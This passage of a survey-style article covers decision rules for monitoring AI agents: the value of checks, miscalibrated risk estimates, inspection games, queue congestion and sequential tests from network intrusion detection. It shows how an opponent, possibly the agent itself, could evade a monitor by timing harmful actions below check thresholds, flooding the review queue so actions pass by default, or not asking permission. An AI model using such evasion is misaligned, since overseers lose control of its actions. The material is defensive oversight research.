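| 0.2% | Allow | 0 | 0.13 |
| 2% | Block | 0.67 | 0.37 |

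At 2%, the monitor would otherwise block the action, so only a clean report could change the decision, and a clean report from the sensitive check is much stronger evidence. At 0.2%, the monitor would otherwise allow the action, so only a flag could change the decision. The sensitive check flags so many harmless actions that a flag from it would not justify blocking.

Herman Chernoff's *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959) deals with long series of observations. At each step, Chernoff's method assumes that the currently most likely hypothesis is true and picks the experiment that would distinguish it fastest from the alternatives. The method is close to optimal when the loss from making an observation is very small compared with the loss from a mistake. Li and colleagues' policy for querying language models follows similar reasoning but also accounts for price and delay. It switches between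 two models as the likelier answer changes.

Chernoff's method can choose badly when only one check is possible. It would pick the sensitive check whether the probability of harm is 0.2% or 2%, because harmlessness is by far the likelier hypothesis in both cases. But at 0.2%, using that check once has no value. A monitor with time for one or two checks should calculate their value directly.

Looking further ahead can also save money. In a harder set of 2,000 simulated cases, Wang and colleagues compared one-step lookahead with a planner that considered every possible sequence of checks. The planner used more than one check in 38% of cases, against 7% for one-step lookahead, but spent 36% less on average. Harmful actions went ahead slightly more often with the planner, at 1.7% against 1.2%, but the total loss was lower. The number of possible sequences grows quickly as checks are added, so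 the researchers used the planner only for comparison.

Some checks either settle the question or return nothing, as when a search for a backup times out. *Sequential Decisions* analyzes such a case. An attempt is worthwhile if the loss it adds is less than the chance of getting an answer multiplied by the loss from deciding now. At a 2% risk of harm and a 50% chance of an answer, the limit is 0.49. A failed attempt doesn't change the odds, so if the first attempt is worthwhile, the best policy is to keep trying until an answer arrives. This assumes each attempt has an independent chance of success. If the search failed because the monitor lacks permission to read the backup server, repeating it is pointless.

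### If the true risk is three times the estimate

All of these calculations start from a probability of harm, and the monitor's estimate may be wrong. Suppose the true risk is always three times the estimate. A free 90% check is useful when the true risk is between 0.11% and 8.3%, which now corresponds to estimates between 0.04% and 2.8%. A monitor that trusts its estimates will still check between 0.11% and 8.3%, and will make mistakes at both ends:

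| Estimated risk | True risk | What the monitor does | What it should do | Extra expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | Allow | Check | 0.17 |
| 2% | 6% | Check | Check | 0 |
| 5% | 15% | Check | Block | 0.74 |

In the last row, running the check makes the decision worse even though the check is free. The monitor would have blocked the action without it. After a clean report, the monitor estimates the odds of harm at 1 to 171 and allows the action, but the true odds are about 1 to 51. The theorem about free evidence doesn't rule this out, because the improvement it guarantees is calculated from the decision-maker's own probabilities, which are wrong here.

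Poor estimates can also stop a monitor from checking at all. When Wang and colleagues gave AMV-GUARD raw confidence scores instead of calibrated probabilities, it ran no checks and let harmful actions through in 65.8% of cases, almost as many as with no gate. After calibration on a tenth of the training data, that share fell to 3.4%, but AMV-GUARD also rejected 14% of the safe actions. With half the data or more, it made neither mistake.

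An operator can correct a consistent error in the monitor's estimates by comparing them with outcomes, but needs outcomes for the whole range of estimates. If the monitor never checks actions it rates below 0.11%, the operator won't find out that those ratings are too low, so the monitor should also check a small random sample of these actions.

Another option is to adjust the thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For a monitor, this would mean using labelled cases to tune the allow and block thresholds separately, instead of deriving both from the losses.

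Sometimes the operator can give only a range for the risk. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the free-evidence theorem does not extend to decision-makers with imprecise probabilities, under several plausible accounts of how they should choose. Calculating the value of a check across the range still helps. If the risk is between 2% and 6%, the 90% check is worth between 0.68 and 0.25, so a monitor can run it whenever it costs less than 0.25, without knowing the exact risk.

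## Opponents who choose when to act

The calculations so far assume that the probability of harm depends only on the agent and its task. If somebody wants a harmful action to pass, that probability also depends on the monitor's rule. For example, a monitor that runs only useful checks never runs the 90% accurate check on actions whose estimated risk is below about 0.11%. An opponent who knows this has a reason to choose harmful actions that the monitor won't check. That opponent may be an outsider who plants instructions for the agent to find, a dishonest user, or the agent itself. Intruders who scan networks slowly to avoid detection and fraudsters who adapt to a new rule behave this way.

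On the fourth view, a deferral rule is therefore a move in a game. The operator should choose the rule in advance, assuming the opponent will learn it, and follow it even when a particular check looks pointless.

### Checks that deter

In the simplest inspection game, an opponent gains *g* from a harmful action that nobody inspects and loses *f* if somebody inspects it. If the monitor inspects each action with probability *q*, an attempt is worth on average

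(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *f*

to the opponent. This is zero when *q* = *g* / (*g* + *f*), and any higher rate makes the attempt a losing bet. The rate depends only on how the opponent's possible loss compares with the possible gain:

| Opponent's loss if an inspection catches the attempt | Inspection rate that removes the incentive |
|---|---|
| One ninth of the gain | 90% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
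| 4 times the gain | 20% |
| 99 times the gain | 1% |

The formula assumes that an inspection always recognises harm. If it does so only 90% of the time, the monitor has to divide these rates by 0.9, so the 20% becomes 22% and the 90% becomes 100%.

Occasional inspections may be enough to deter an employee who would be fired for misusing an agent. Someone who plants instructions on a web page loses very little when a monitor blocks one attempt, so the monitor would have to inspect almost everything to deter them. Less frequent inspections would still prevent some harm.

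### Why the operator has to commit

Suppose each inspection adds a loss of 0.5 and always catches harm, while a harmful action that passes causes a loss of 100. Suppose also that an inspection rate of 20% is enough to deter the opponent. While the opponent is deterred, every inspection finds nothing, and the operator could avoid a loss of 0.5 by skipping any one of them. But if the operator stops inspecting, the opponent will attempt harmful actions again.

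Without commitment, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) has both sides acting at random. The opponent attempts harm in 0.5% of actions, because at that rate, skipping an inspection has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as carrying it out. The operator inspects 20% of actions, and the average loss is 0.5 per action. If the operator can commit to inspecting the same 20%, or very slightly more to break the opponent's tie between attempting harm and not, the opponent stops attempting harm. The average loss then falls to 0.1, all of it from inspections.

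*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes an inspector who announces a strategy and is bound by it as a leader. The opponent may know the inspection rate, but not which actions the monitor will inspect. A software monitor can reliably follow a random inspection rule, but its operator may be tempted to lower the rate after months of inspections that found nothing.

Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studied an inspector with a limited number of inspections, which the opponent can count. Suppose the inspector has one inspection for ten actions, and an opponent who is caught loses as much as a successful violation would gain. The best schedule gives each of the first nine actions a 1 in 11 chance of inspection and the last a 2 in 11 chance. If the inspector commits to this schedule, the opponent behaves until the inspection is used and can then violate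 without risk. If a monitor instead makes a fresh random draw for every action, the opponent always faces some risk, but the monitor's workload varies more. Von Stengel also showed that the best schedule doesn't depend on whether earlier violations succeeded, which is useful because a monitor usually has no record of the violations it missed.

### Random and scheduled checks

Random timing is less attractive when inspections are also a way to learn. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator and a firm whose quality switches between high and low. The firm's hidden effort makes high quality more likely, and its profit depends on its reputation, which each inspection updates. The regulator should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment, if it mainly wants to motivate effort, and on fixed dates if it mainly wants information.

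The reason is that the firm is rewarded for effort only at the next inspection, and the reward is worth less the longer the wait. Suppose an inspection's value to the firm shrinks exponentially at a rate of 1 per month of waiting, because the firm is impatient and quality may change. Suppose also that the firm makes an effort only if the next inspection is always worth at least half as much as an immediate one. With fixed dates, the incentive is weakest just after an inspection, so inspections can be at most ln 2 (about 0.69) months apart, which requires about 1.44 a month. Random inspections averaging one a month give exactly the required incentive at every moment, with 31% fewer inspections.

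But a random inspection may come just after the last one, when there is little new to learn. If both purposes matter, the best policy can be a mixture. The regulator leaves each firm alone for a fixed period after an inspection, inspects some firms as soon as that period ends, and inspects the rest at random times after that. Varas and colleagues assume that the regulator can commit to its policy, and point out that a regulator with many firms could approximate the random part by inspecting a fixed fraction in each period.

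In other models, fixed inspection dates can be best even for incentives. Ball (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, found that periodic inspections are best when work mainly speeds up a breakthrough, and random ones when it mainly delays a breakdown. In Wagner and Knoepfle's *Relational enforcement* (2021), fixed inspection cycles achieve the most compliance when the inspected party can report its own violations. Preventing harm by an agent is closer to delaying a breakdown, which favours random checks unless the agent reports its own mistakes. But all of these models concern conduct that lasts until the next inspection, whereas a deletion is over in a second, so the monitor has to inspect the action itself.

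### Taking control back without evidence

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for a resource such as a server or a password. Either can take control at any time by making a move, but a player finds out who had control only by moving. A player's score is the share of time in control minus a penalty proportional to how often they move. The defender of an agent system could, for instance, regularly rebuild the agent's working environment from a clean copy, which removes an intruder even if no monitor has noticed one.

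If neither player learns anything about the other, evenly spaced moves with a random starting point beat random gaps of the same average length. Even spacing fails against an attacker who learns when the defender last moved, because the attacker can move immediately after each defender move and hold the resource nearly all the time. The defender can prevent this by drawing the gaps from an exponential distribution, so that knowing the time since the last move doesn't help predict the next one. The attacker's best reply is then to move at regular intervals or give up.

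A defender who loses few points per move can force the attacker out by moving so often that the attacker no longer gains from taking control. When each move takes twice as many points from the attacker as from the defender, exponentially distributed gaps between the defender's moves give the defender a score of 0.50. In simulations, adding a fixed pause before each random gap raised the score to 0.72. Across the ratios of move penalties that van Dijk and colleagues tried, the improvement ranged from about 15% to 140%. The pause lets both sides move less often. Varas and colleagues' mixed policy similarly has a quiet period before the random checks begin.

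Van Dijk and colleagues also found that the defender sometimes gains by revealing its strategy while keeping the timing of individual moves secret. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) extends the game to insiders but keeps the assumption that one player or the other controls the whole resource. That assumption fits a stolen password better than an agent that misuses one of its many permissions.

### Filling the reviewer's queue

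An opponent can also change what it costs to wait. Suppose a reviewer clears 60 cases an hour on average, and both the arrivals and the review times are random. In the standard model of such a queue, the average number of minutes from arrival to decision is 60 divided by the spare capacity in cases per hour:

| Cases arriving per hour | Average wait, including review | Share waiting over 30 minutes |
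|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 minutes | 0.7% |
| 55 | 12 minutes | 8% |
| 58 | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 59 | 60 minutes | 61% |

Eight extra cases take eight minutes of the reviewer's time but make everyone's wait five times as long. At 60 or more arrivals an hour, the queue grows without limit. Even harmless cases can cause these delays if they are suspicious enough for the monitor to defer them.

An opponent who lengthens the review queue can also turn a deferral into an approval. Suppose each minute of waiting adds a loss of 0.02 and the reviewer is right 90% of the time. For an action with a 0.5% estimated risk, under the usual losses of 100 and 1, review reduces the expected loss by 0.35 before counting the delay. A six-minute wait adds only 0.12, so the monitor defers. A 30-minute wait adds 0.60, so a monitor that weighs the delay allows the action without review.

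One defence is to limit how many cases each agent can send. Suppose 25 agents normally send two cases an hour each. With a limit of four, a single hijacked agent can raise arrivals only from 50 to 52 an hour, and the average wait to 7.5 minutes. An opponent who controls four agents can still raise arrivals to 58 an hour, so the limit should also apply to whatever the agents share, such as a user account. The limit also penalises an honest agent with an unusually delicate task.

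Another defence is to review high-stakes actions first. If 10 of the 58 cases are high-stakes and the reviewer finishes the current case before taking the next, those 10 wait about 2 minutes on average and the others about 36. Priority should depend on what the action could destroy rather than how suspicious it looks, since an opponent may find it easy to make harmless actions look suspicious. The high-priority queue also needs its own limit, or an opponent can fill it. Priority protects the most important decisions but doesn't reduce the total wait, so more of the other cases run out of time.

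### When time runs out

If nobody has reviewed an action by the deadline, the monitor has to refuse or allow it. If it refuses by default, an opponent can stop other people's work just by slowing the queue, and if it allows by default, a harmful action will go through whenever the review isn't finished in time.

With a 30-minute deadline and 58 arrivals an hour, refusing unreviewed actions would stop about 18 of the 50 genuine cases each hour, a loss of 18 if they are all harmless. Allowing them would give each harmful action a 37% chance of getting through, an expected loss of 37 per harmful action. Allowing is therefore worse if the opponent submits more than about one harmful action every two hours.

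When the queue is congested, it is safer for the monitor to set its default by an action's consequences than by its estimated risk. It can refuse a deletion that nobody can undo and let an easily reversed edit run under watch. Allowing actions with an estimated risk below 1% works for ordinary congestion. But when an opponent has caused the congestion, the queued actions are no longer a typical sample, and an estimate based on normal traffic may be much too low. Claude Code's open-ended holds amount to refusals that somebody can later lift, and the AI developer with the 30-minute limit on alerts also stops the activity by default.

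### When knowing more makes things worse

A lone decision-maker can't expect to lose by looking at free evidence, but a player in a game can if the opponent knows about the evidence. Suppose a monitor recognises every job that an opponent has tampered with, and loses 100 if it allows one. Half of all jobs are routine and half are urgent. The monitor loses 1 if it blocks a routine job and 150 if it blocks an urgent one. The opponent can't tell which jobs are urgent. It gains 3 if a tampered job runs and loses 1 if the monitor blocks it.

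| | Monitor can't see urgency | Monitor can see urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered routine job | Block | Block |
| Tampered urgent job | Block | Allow |
| Opponent's average gain from tampering | −1 | +1 |
| What the opponent does | Stays away | Tampers |
| Monitor's average loss per job | 0 | 50.5 |

A monitor that can't see urgency blocks every tampered job, because blocking loses 75.5 on average and allowing loses 100. Once it can see urgency, it does better to allow each urgent job, so an opponent gains from tampering.

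The information does no harm if the opponent doesn't know the monitor has it, or if the monitor can commit to ignoring it. An operator may therefore do better with a rule that blocks all tampered jobs, even though an exception would look reasonable in each urgent case. The example works only because the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed, since blocking an urgent job hurts the operator without helping the opponent. In a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is always the other's gain, extra information can't hurt the player who receives it.

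### Intrusion response as a stopping game

*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) models network defense as a zero-sum game in which evidence arrives over time and the attacker adapts to the defender. The attacker chooses when to start an intrusion into a company network and when to break it off. The defender sees only security alerts, which ordinary users also trigger, and has seven defensive actions to use in a fixed order. The mildest revokes user certificates, and the last blocks all outside traffic. The attacker sees the same alerts and the defender's past actions.

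Hammar and Stadler proved that the defender's best reply to any given attacker is to act once the probability of an intrusion passes a threshold. The threshold never falls as the defender uses up actions, so the later, drastic actions require at least as much evidence as the earlier, mild ones. The proof assumes that larger alert counts are stronger evidence of an intrusion, which their measurements largely supported. In equilibrium, however, both sides generally have to randomise. In the strategies Hammar and Stadler computed, the defender becomes more likely to act as the probability of an intrusion rises, but there is no single point at which the attacker knows a response is certain.

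The researchers built a working replica of a network with 31 devices, real attack commands and simulated clients. They measured alerts on it over 23,000 time steps of 30 seconds each and used the data to build a faster simulation. In the simulation, attacker and defender repeatedly learned replies to each other's past strategies, which the researchers then tested on the replica. Intrusions lasted an average of two steps against the learned defender and three against a rule based on Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system. A rule that acted on any alert cut the average to nearly zero, but only by using up its defensive actions before an intrusion began, which blocked nearly all traffic. Both fixed rules did worse as the attacker adapted, while the learned strategy improved.

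The defender's prospects were worst when it put the probability of an intrusion at about 25%. Hammar and Stadler suggest that the attacker wants the defender to be unsure, but not so worried that it acts before the attack starts. Their attacker controls only the timing, though, and draws its commands at random from a fixed list, so we can learn little from the results about opponents who change the form of an attack.

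The 2023 game also requires the defender to have a good model of the alerts and of the attacker. In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024), each player starts with a possibly mistaken model and revises it during play. On a testbed, this produced effective strategies faster than existing reinforcement learning methods. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes a platform for such experiments. In its network-traffic tests, learned strategies clearly beat a fixed rule that blocks traffic when the probability of compromise exceeds 75%. That rule is a weak baseline unless its threshold happens to match the losses. With the 100-to-1 losses, the threshold would be 1%. For safety reasons, Hammar has not tested the strategies on a production network. The most recent related work, *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated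 Attack Inference* (2026), uses language models to infer what an attacker has done and tests recovery commands on a replica.

### When the agent knows more than its supervisor

Sometimes the agent has the decisive information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a coding agent that proposes to rewrite a login system for a non-technical chief executive. After reading the code, the agent knows whether the change would expose a hidden bug, while the executive knows only that the chance is 30%. The payoff from the change is 430 if the code is sound and −840 if it isn't, so the expected payoff is 49. The agent can go ahead or ask first, and asking first reduces the payoff by 100.

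If the executive doesn't treat a question as a warning, the odds still favour the change, so the executive approves it. The agent foresees this and doesn't ask, and the bug goes live. But if both understand that the agent asks only when it has found a problem, the executive stops the change, and the loss is 100 instead of 840. The agent isn't sure how much the executive minds login failures, but even if it puts the chance of an objection at only 50%, this shared understanding is worth an average of 96 per proposal.

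Asking the executive works only if the agent asks selectively. If the agent asked about every change, a question would not alter the 30% probability of a bug, which is below the 34% at which the executive would step in. This may be part of the problem with permission prompts that users almost always approve. If the game is repeated, the executive can also learn from the damage, but only after it has happened.

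In Tong's model, the agent and the executive share the same goal, so there is no opponent. The executive can intervene only if the agent asks a question, so an agent trying to get the harmful change through would not ask. The agent's questions can therefore help with honest mistakes, but a separate monitor still has to choose which actions to inspect among those the agent doesn't ask about.

### The case against planning for the worst

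Operators who mostly see honest mistakes object that these measures make them spend effort on an opponent they don't have. Random checks don't deter an agent that misreads "clean up old branches", because it isn't weighing the risk of inspection. The checks only catch mistakes in proportion to how many actions they cover.

In the earlier example of a million actions, 1,000 of them harmful, a reviewer who clears 60 an hour would take about 3,300 hours to inspect a random 20% and would catch about 200 harmful actions. Reviewing only the 10,890 actions that the monitor flags would take about 180 hours and cover 900 of the harmful ones. Varas and colleagues' results also support the objection, since the best policy tends towards scheduled reviews when the inspected party already cares about quality.

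The savings last only as long as nobody exploits the unflagged actions. An operator could have the reviewer also check a random 1% of those actions, but this would take another 165 hours and nearly double the reviewer's workload. Even then, an opponent who knows how to avoid the flag would be deterred only if they stood to lose at least 99 times as much from being caught as they hoped to gain.

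## Sequential tests in network intrusion detection

Attackers often begin by scanning a network, trying to connect to many addresses to find servers they could break into. Since 2004, researchers have tried using sequential tests to detect scans in recorded traffic, where attackers and ordinary users may not follow the probabilities that the theory assumes.

### The threshold random walk

Someone scanning a network doesn't know which addresses have a working server, so most of their attempts fail, while an ordinary user usually connects to a server that exists. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) uses this difference in a test called the threshold random walk, which records whether each outside computer's first attempt to reach each new address succeeds.

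They assumed that 80% of a harmless computer's attempts succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and a success has a ratio of 1/4, so each success cancels one failure. With targets of 1% false alarms and 1% misses, Wald's boundaries are 99 and 1/99. Three more failures than successes give a ratio of 64, and four more give 256. The test therefore flags a computer when it has four more failures than successes, and clears it when it has four more successes than failures.

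If the assumed rates are right, the test takes 6.6 attempts on average. A test that used a fixed number of attempts would need 13 to keep both error rates below 1%.

### Results at two laboratories

Jung and colleagues developed the method on six day-long recordings and evaluated it on two more, one from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBL), where about 4% of addresses were in use, and one from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), where 42% were. The next table shows how many computers the test flagged. It excludes computers that contacted fewer than four addresses, because the test needs at least four to decide.

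| Type of outside computer | Flagged at LBL | Flagged at ICSI |
|---|---|---|
| Known scanners | 122 of 122 | 7 of 7 |
| Known web worms | 27 of 32 | 45 of 51 |
| Computers trying ports that the firewall blocks | 13,059 of 13,257 | None present |
| Suspected scanners | 659 of 692 | 234 of 236 |
| Presumed harmless | 33 of 2,811 | 0 of 96 |

The test flagged the known scanners after an average of 4.0 addresses at LBL and 4.3 at ICSI, and never needed more than six. These averages are lower than the 6.6 attempts calculated above because nearly all of a real scanner's attempts failed. The worms it missed scanned so slowly that the recordings ended before the test had enough data to decide.

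The 33 false alarms at LBL were 1.2% of the presumed harmless computers, close to the 1% target. Twenty-nine of the 33 were web crawlers, which visit many sites automatically, or proxies, which pass on traffic for many users. Three were computers that LBL had contacted first and whose routine follow-up queries it then refused. Exempting computers that LBL contacts first would remove those three.

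In these simulations, the detector knew immediately whether each connection would succeed. A real detector would have to wait briefly for a reply or keep a list of open services.

### Labels that rely on the same signal

After Jung and colleagues set aside the known scanners, the worms and the computers trying blocked ports, 116,386 computers at LBL had no label. For nearly all of these, connections had failed at either almost none or almost all of the addresses they tried. The researchers labelled those with a failure rate below 80% as harmless and the rest as suspected scanners. They call their argument for these labels "nearly circular".

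The random walk then uses the same failures, so it is almost certain to catch the suspected scanners. The computers trying blocked ports were also easy to catch, since the firewall made their attempts fail. The random walk caught 72 of the 83 worms, and this result is better evidence because the laboratories' existing detector had identified the worms by the content they sent. They may even have been harder to catch than most, since that detector could recognise a worm only after it had reached a web server.

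The test also assumes that a computer's attempts succeed or fail independently. If a scanner alternates between active and inactive addresses, the sum moves up and down without ever reaching a boundary. An attacker who already knows some working servers could do this deliberately. Runs of related failures can instead cause false alarms. One of LBL's false alarms appears to have been a mail program working through an outdated address list. Its four failures probably had one cause, but the test counted them as four separate pieces of evidence.

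### Comparison with Bro and Snort

Jung and colleagues also compared the random walk with two systems that count contacts. Bro, an intrusion detection system now called Zeek, flagged a computer at these laboratories once it had tried 20 different addresses. For common services such as the web, it counted only failed attempts. Snort flagged any computer that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds. The comparison at LBL left out worms and blocked ports:

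| | Random walk | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known scanners flagged, of 121 | 121 | 121 | 63 |
| Average addresses contacted by those scanners before the alarm | 4.0 | 21.4 | 16.8 |
| Suspected scanners flagged, of 692 | 659 | 0 | 28 |
| Harmless computers flagged, of 2,811 | 30 | 0 | 57 |

Bro flagged none of the suspected scanners, but this is little evidence against it, because the group included only computers Bro had not flagged. The known scanners allow a fairer comparison, although Bro supplied those labels too. The random walk flagged each known scanner after it had tried about 17 fewer addresses than Bro needed, or 2,100 fewer in total, but it raised 30 false alarms and Bro raised none. On these figures alone, the random walk is better unless wrongly blocking a computer is more than 70 times as bad as letting a scanner try one more address.

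The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from sequential testing, because the random walk also counts successful connections in a computer's favor, which Bro and Snort do not. With these settings, the random walk is just a counter of failures minus successes.

Faster detection also produced more alarms than LBL could act on. The random walk flagged nearly 14,000 computers in a day, and the laboratory's blocking system couldn't handle thousands of new blocks a day.

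### Computers that become infected

The random walk test ends once it has cleared a computer, but a network's own computers may behave normally for weeks before a worm infects them. Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, therefore never let the likelihood ratio fall below 1, which makes the test a version of Page's CUSUM. They assumed that new contacts succeed 70% of the time for healthy computers and 10% of the time for infected ones. Because the test runs again at every new contact, they set a strict false-alarm target of 0.005%. With these settings, an alarm takes at least ten failures.

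Often a contact can be counted as a failure only after three seconds without a reply, and a fast worm can contact thousands of addresses in that time. Schechter and colleagues therefore added a credit system. Each computer starts with ten credits, uses one for every new contact and gets two back if the contact succeeds. When a computer runs out, the system blocks further new contacts, apart from a small allowance. A healthy computer soon regains the credits it uses, while a worm can make only about ten contacts before the test has their results.

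They tested this on two recordings from an internet provider, which contained 12 infected or scanning computers. They compared it with a throttle that lets a computer contact about one new address per second and quarantines the computer if too many requests pile up.

| | Sequential test with credits | Throttle |
|---|---|---|
| Worms and scanners caught, of 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Alarms for file-sharing programs | 17 | 5 |
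| Other false alarms | 6 | 0 |
| Other computers slowed unnecessarily | 0 | 143 |

The throttle stopped a fast worm after six or seven contacts, compared with ten for the sequential test. But it allowed two slower scanners 102 and 526 contacts, while the sequential test stopped both after ten. A single outage that made many servers unreachable at once seems to have caused three of the test's false alarms.

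### Combining failures with speed

A worm that carries a list of working servers rarely fails to connect, so neither version of the test would notice it. In *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008) added the time between new contacts as evidence. Their combined test multiplies the likelihood ratio for failed connections by the one for the time between contacts. They used recordings of about 4,400 computers, ten of which they wanted to detect, including two web crawlers that stood in for worms with target lists.

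| Rule | Missed, of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on speed and failure rate | 0 | 66 |
| Sequential test on failures | 3 | 28 |
| Sequential test on speed | 2 | 5 |
| Combined sequential test | 1 | 6 |
| Alarm if either separate test raises one | 0 | 33 |

The combined test avoided most of the false alarms raised by the fixed limits but missed one target. However, the fixed limits were rough cut-offs of five new contacts per second and a 50% failure rate, and the researchers chose the settings for the sequential tests using the same recordings, which favours those tests. The combined test did only slightly better than speed alone, catching one more target but raising one more false alarm.

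### When a failed connection means less

Routers on fast links often keep only a sample of the packets they handle. *Impact of Packet Sampling on Portscan Detection* (Mai, Sridharan and colleagues, 2006) tested how this affects a random walk that counts a connection as failed if it consists of a single opening packet. On a wireless network with 65 known scanners, keeping one packet in ten raised false alarms from 20 to 167 and the number of scanners caught from 50 to 62. On a backbone link, keeping one packet in a thousand reduced the share of scanners caught from 80% to 30%.

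Light sampling causes false alarms because it often leaves only the opening packet of a successful connection, which then looks like a failure. With heavier sampling, too few connections remain for the test to reach a decision. Mai and colleagues calculated that an apparent failure in sampled backbone traffic has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03, while the test still uses a ratio of 4. At the correct value, the test would need about 155 failures in a row to reach a boundary of 99. A method that also used the number of different addresses a computer contacted raised far fewer false alarms.

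Failed connections can also be poor evidence of scanning when users switch their machines off. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, ran the random walk on two weeks of traffic from a university network that let users run any service they liked. They counted an alarm as false if the flagged computer had tried to reach only services that were active at some point in the recording. With the usual settings, 2,383 of 5,071 alarms (47%) were false, typically because somebody had turned off or disconnected the machine running the service.

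Across ten settings, 19% to 50% of flagged computers were false positives, and the 19% came from a setting that flagged only 57 computers. Lowering the assumed success rate of harmless computers from 80% to 60% more than halved the number of alarms, but half of the remaining alarms were false. On a second university network, where most users couldn't install software, false positives made up less than 1% of flagged computers at every setting. A broader definition of false positives raised that share to as much as 24%.

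Alsaleh and van Oorschot's fix keeps a record of recently active services and ignores failed attempts to reach them. When the record covered one week and had three days to fill, the fix removed 77% of the false positives on the open network, and an average of 16% of the remaining alarms were false. Some of this improvement comes from how the data were labeled, because the labels also rely on records of active services. The fix also flagged 43% fewer computers, but the evaluation did not measure how many real scanners it missed.

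### Tests on recent datasets

In *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026) tested a method that needs no examples of attacks. They train a model to reconstruct normal traffic and accumulate evidence from its errors, which should grow when the traffic is abnormal. They set the decision boundaries without assuming that the errors follow any particular distribution. For comparison, they built a version of Wald's test by fitting Gaussian distributions to labelled errors from normal and abnormal traffic. They set targets of 5% for both misses and false alarms.

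| | Misses, new method | Misses, fitted Wald test | Average observations before a verdict on abnormal traffic, new method | The same, fitted Wald test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service attacks | 0.4% | 31.0% | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| One device posing as another | 1.0% | 14.8% | 13.5 | 1.3 |

The fitted test was faster, but its miss rate was far above its target. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos attribute the high miss rate to errors that don't follow a normal distribution, which makes the likelihood ratios wrong. Labelled examples of both kinds of traffic did not prevent this.

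They also compared their method with detectors that average a fixed number of observations. On the denial-of-service attacks, the best of these needed at least 20 observations to match the accuracy the sequential method reached after six. This is better evidence for stopping early than the comparison with Bro, because both detectors used the errors of a model trained on normal traffic. However, each test sequence was entirely normal or entirely abnormal, so this comparison didn't test attacks that begin partway through a sequence.

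Yan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SweepSketch*, studied carpet-bombing attacks, which end very quickly. These attacks flood a whole block of addresses while sending each one too little traffic to trigger an alarm. The attackers often forge the source addresses, so a test that follows each source, like the random walk, can't build up a consistent record. Yan and colleagues instead run CUSUM on each block of destination addresses and update it with every packet.

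Packets to two new addresses in a row are enough to cross the sequential test's boundary. Because some ordinary services also spread traffic over many addresses, an alarm also requires more new addresses than usual for that address block, typically 12 if the block has been quiet. In attacks lasting half a second, the first alarm came before the end 95.6% of the time. A detector that decides only at the end of a window of several seconds would usually decide after such an attack was over. In 49.3% of the recordings of real attacks, the detector raised an alarm within the first second.

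In 2018 work by Ring, Landes and Hotho, cited in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), classifiers trained on labelled traffic detected scans better than a sequential test, but labelled traffic is hard to obtain from a working network. Simple rules also remain in use. *immUNITY* (2026), for example, detects scans with thresholds based on a Zeek rule.

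### From scans to agent actions

Sequential tests suit scan detection because a scanner makes many similar attempts before doing serious harm. A single attempt is weak evidence, but a detector can observe several and still block the scanner in time to prevent a break-in. LBL reported that attackers usually compromised a machine within hours when its blocking system failed, but took days to weeks when the system worked.

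An agent that searches for access tokens after an authentication error behaves somewhat like a scanner. It may try several files or accounts without success before it finds one it can misuse, and a monitor could add up those failures. The agent that deletes remote branches may take only one harmful action, so even a test that needs only four observations would be too slow. The number of observations matters more than the time they take. A half-second flood contains many packets, while an agent may work for an hour and then delete a database with one command.

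Harm was also far more common in the scanning data. At LBL, 83% of the computers that contacted at least four addresses were scanners, worms or otherwise suspect, so more than 99% of alarms were correct. An alarm had a likelihood ratio of about 84, close to the 90 for the flag in the first worked example. With that ratio, only about 8% of alarms would be correct if 1 in 1,000 agent sessions were harmful.

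An agent's many successful tool calls could also hide a few suspicious failures. Schechter and colleagues suggest a separate test for each network service, so that successful connections to one can't mask a scan of another. A monitor could similarly keep separate sums for reading credentials, contacting new recipients and changing permissions. It would need to know when a service is down, because an outage can make a harmless agent fail repeatedly.

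The credit system may be the easiest part to adapt. An operator could let an agent email three new recipients, then hold further messages to new recipients until the user confirms that the earlier ones were appropriate. This limits the harm while the monitor gathers evidence, as long as no single message can do most of the damage.

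## Single looks, second looks and sequential tests on AI systems

The designer of a scan detector can assume that 80% of harmless connections succeed and calculate likelihood ratios from that. A monitor of an AI system usually relies on another model's scores, and nobody knows beforehand how those scores are distributed when the system behaves well or badly. Researchers and developers have tried three approaches: learning the distributions from labelled examples and running a sequential test, putting a threshold directly on the scores, and sending suspicious cases to a second check.

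### How E-valuator builds a test from scores

E-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues released in December 2025, works with any verifier, meaning a model that scores an agent's progress after each step. An operator sets it up as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred runs, with the verifier's score after each step and a label for whether the final answer was correct.
2. For each step number, train a simple classifier to predict from all the scores so far whether the run will fail. Dividing the predicted odds of failure by the odds before any scores gives a likelihood ratio.
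3. Choose how high this ratio must rise to trigger an alarm.

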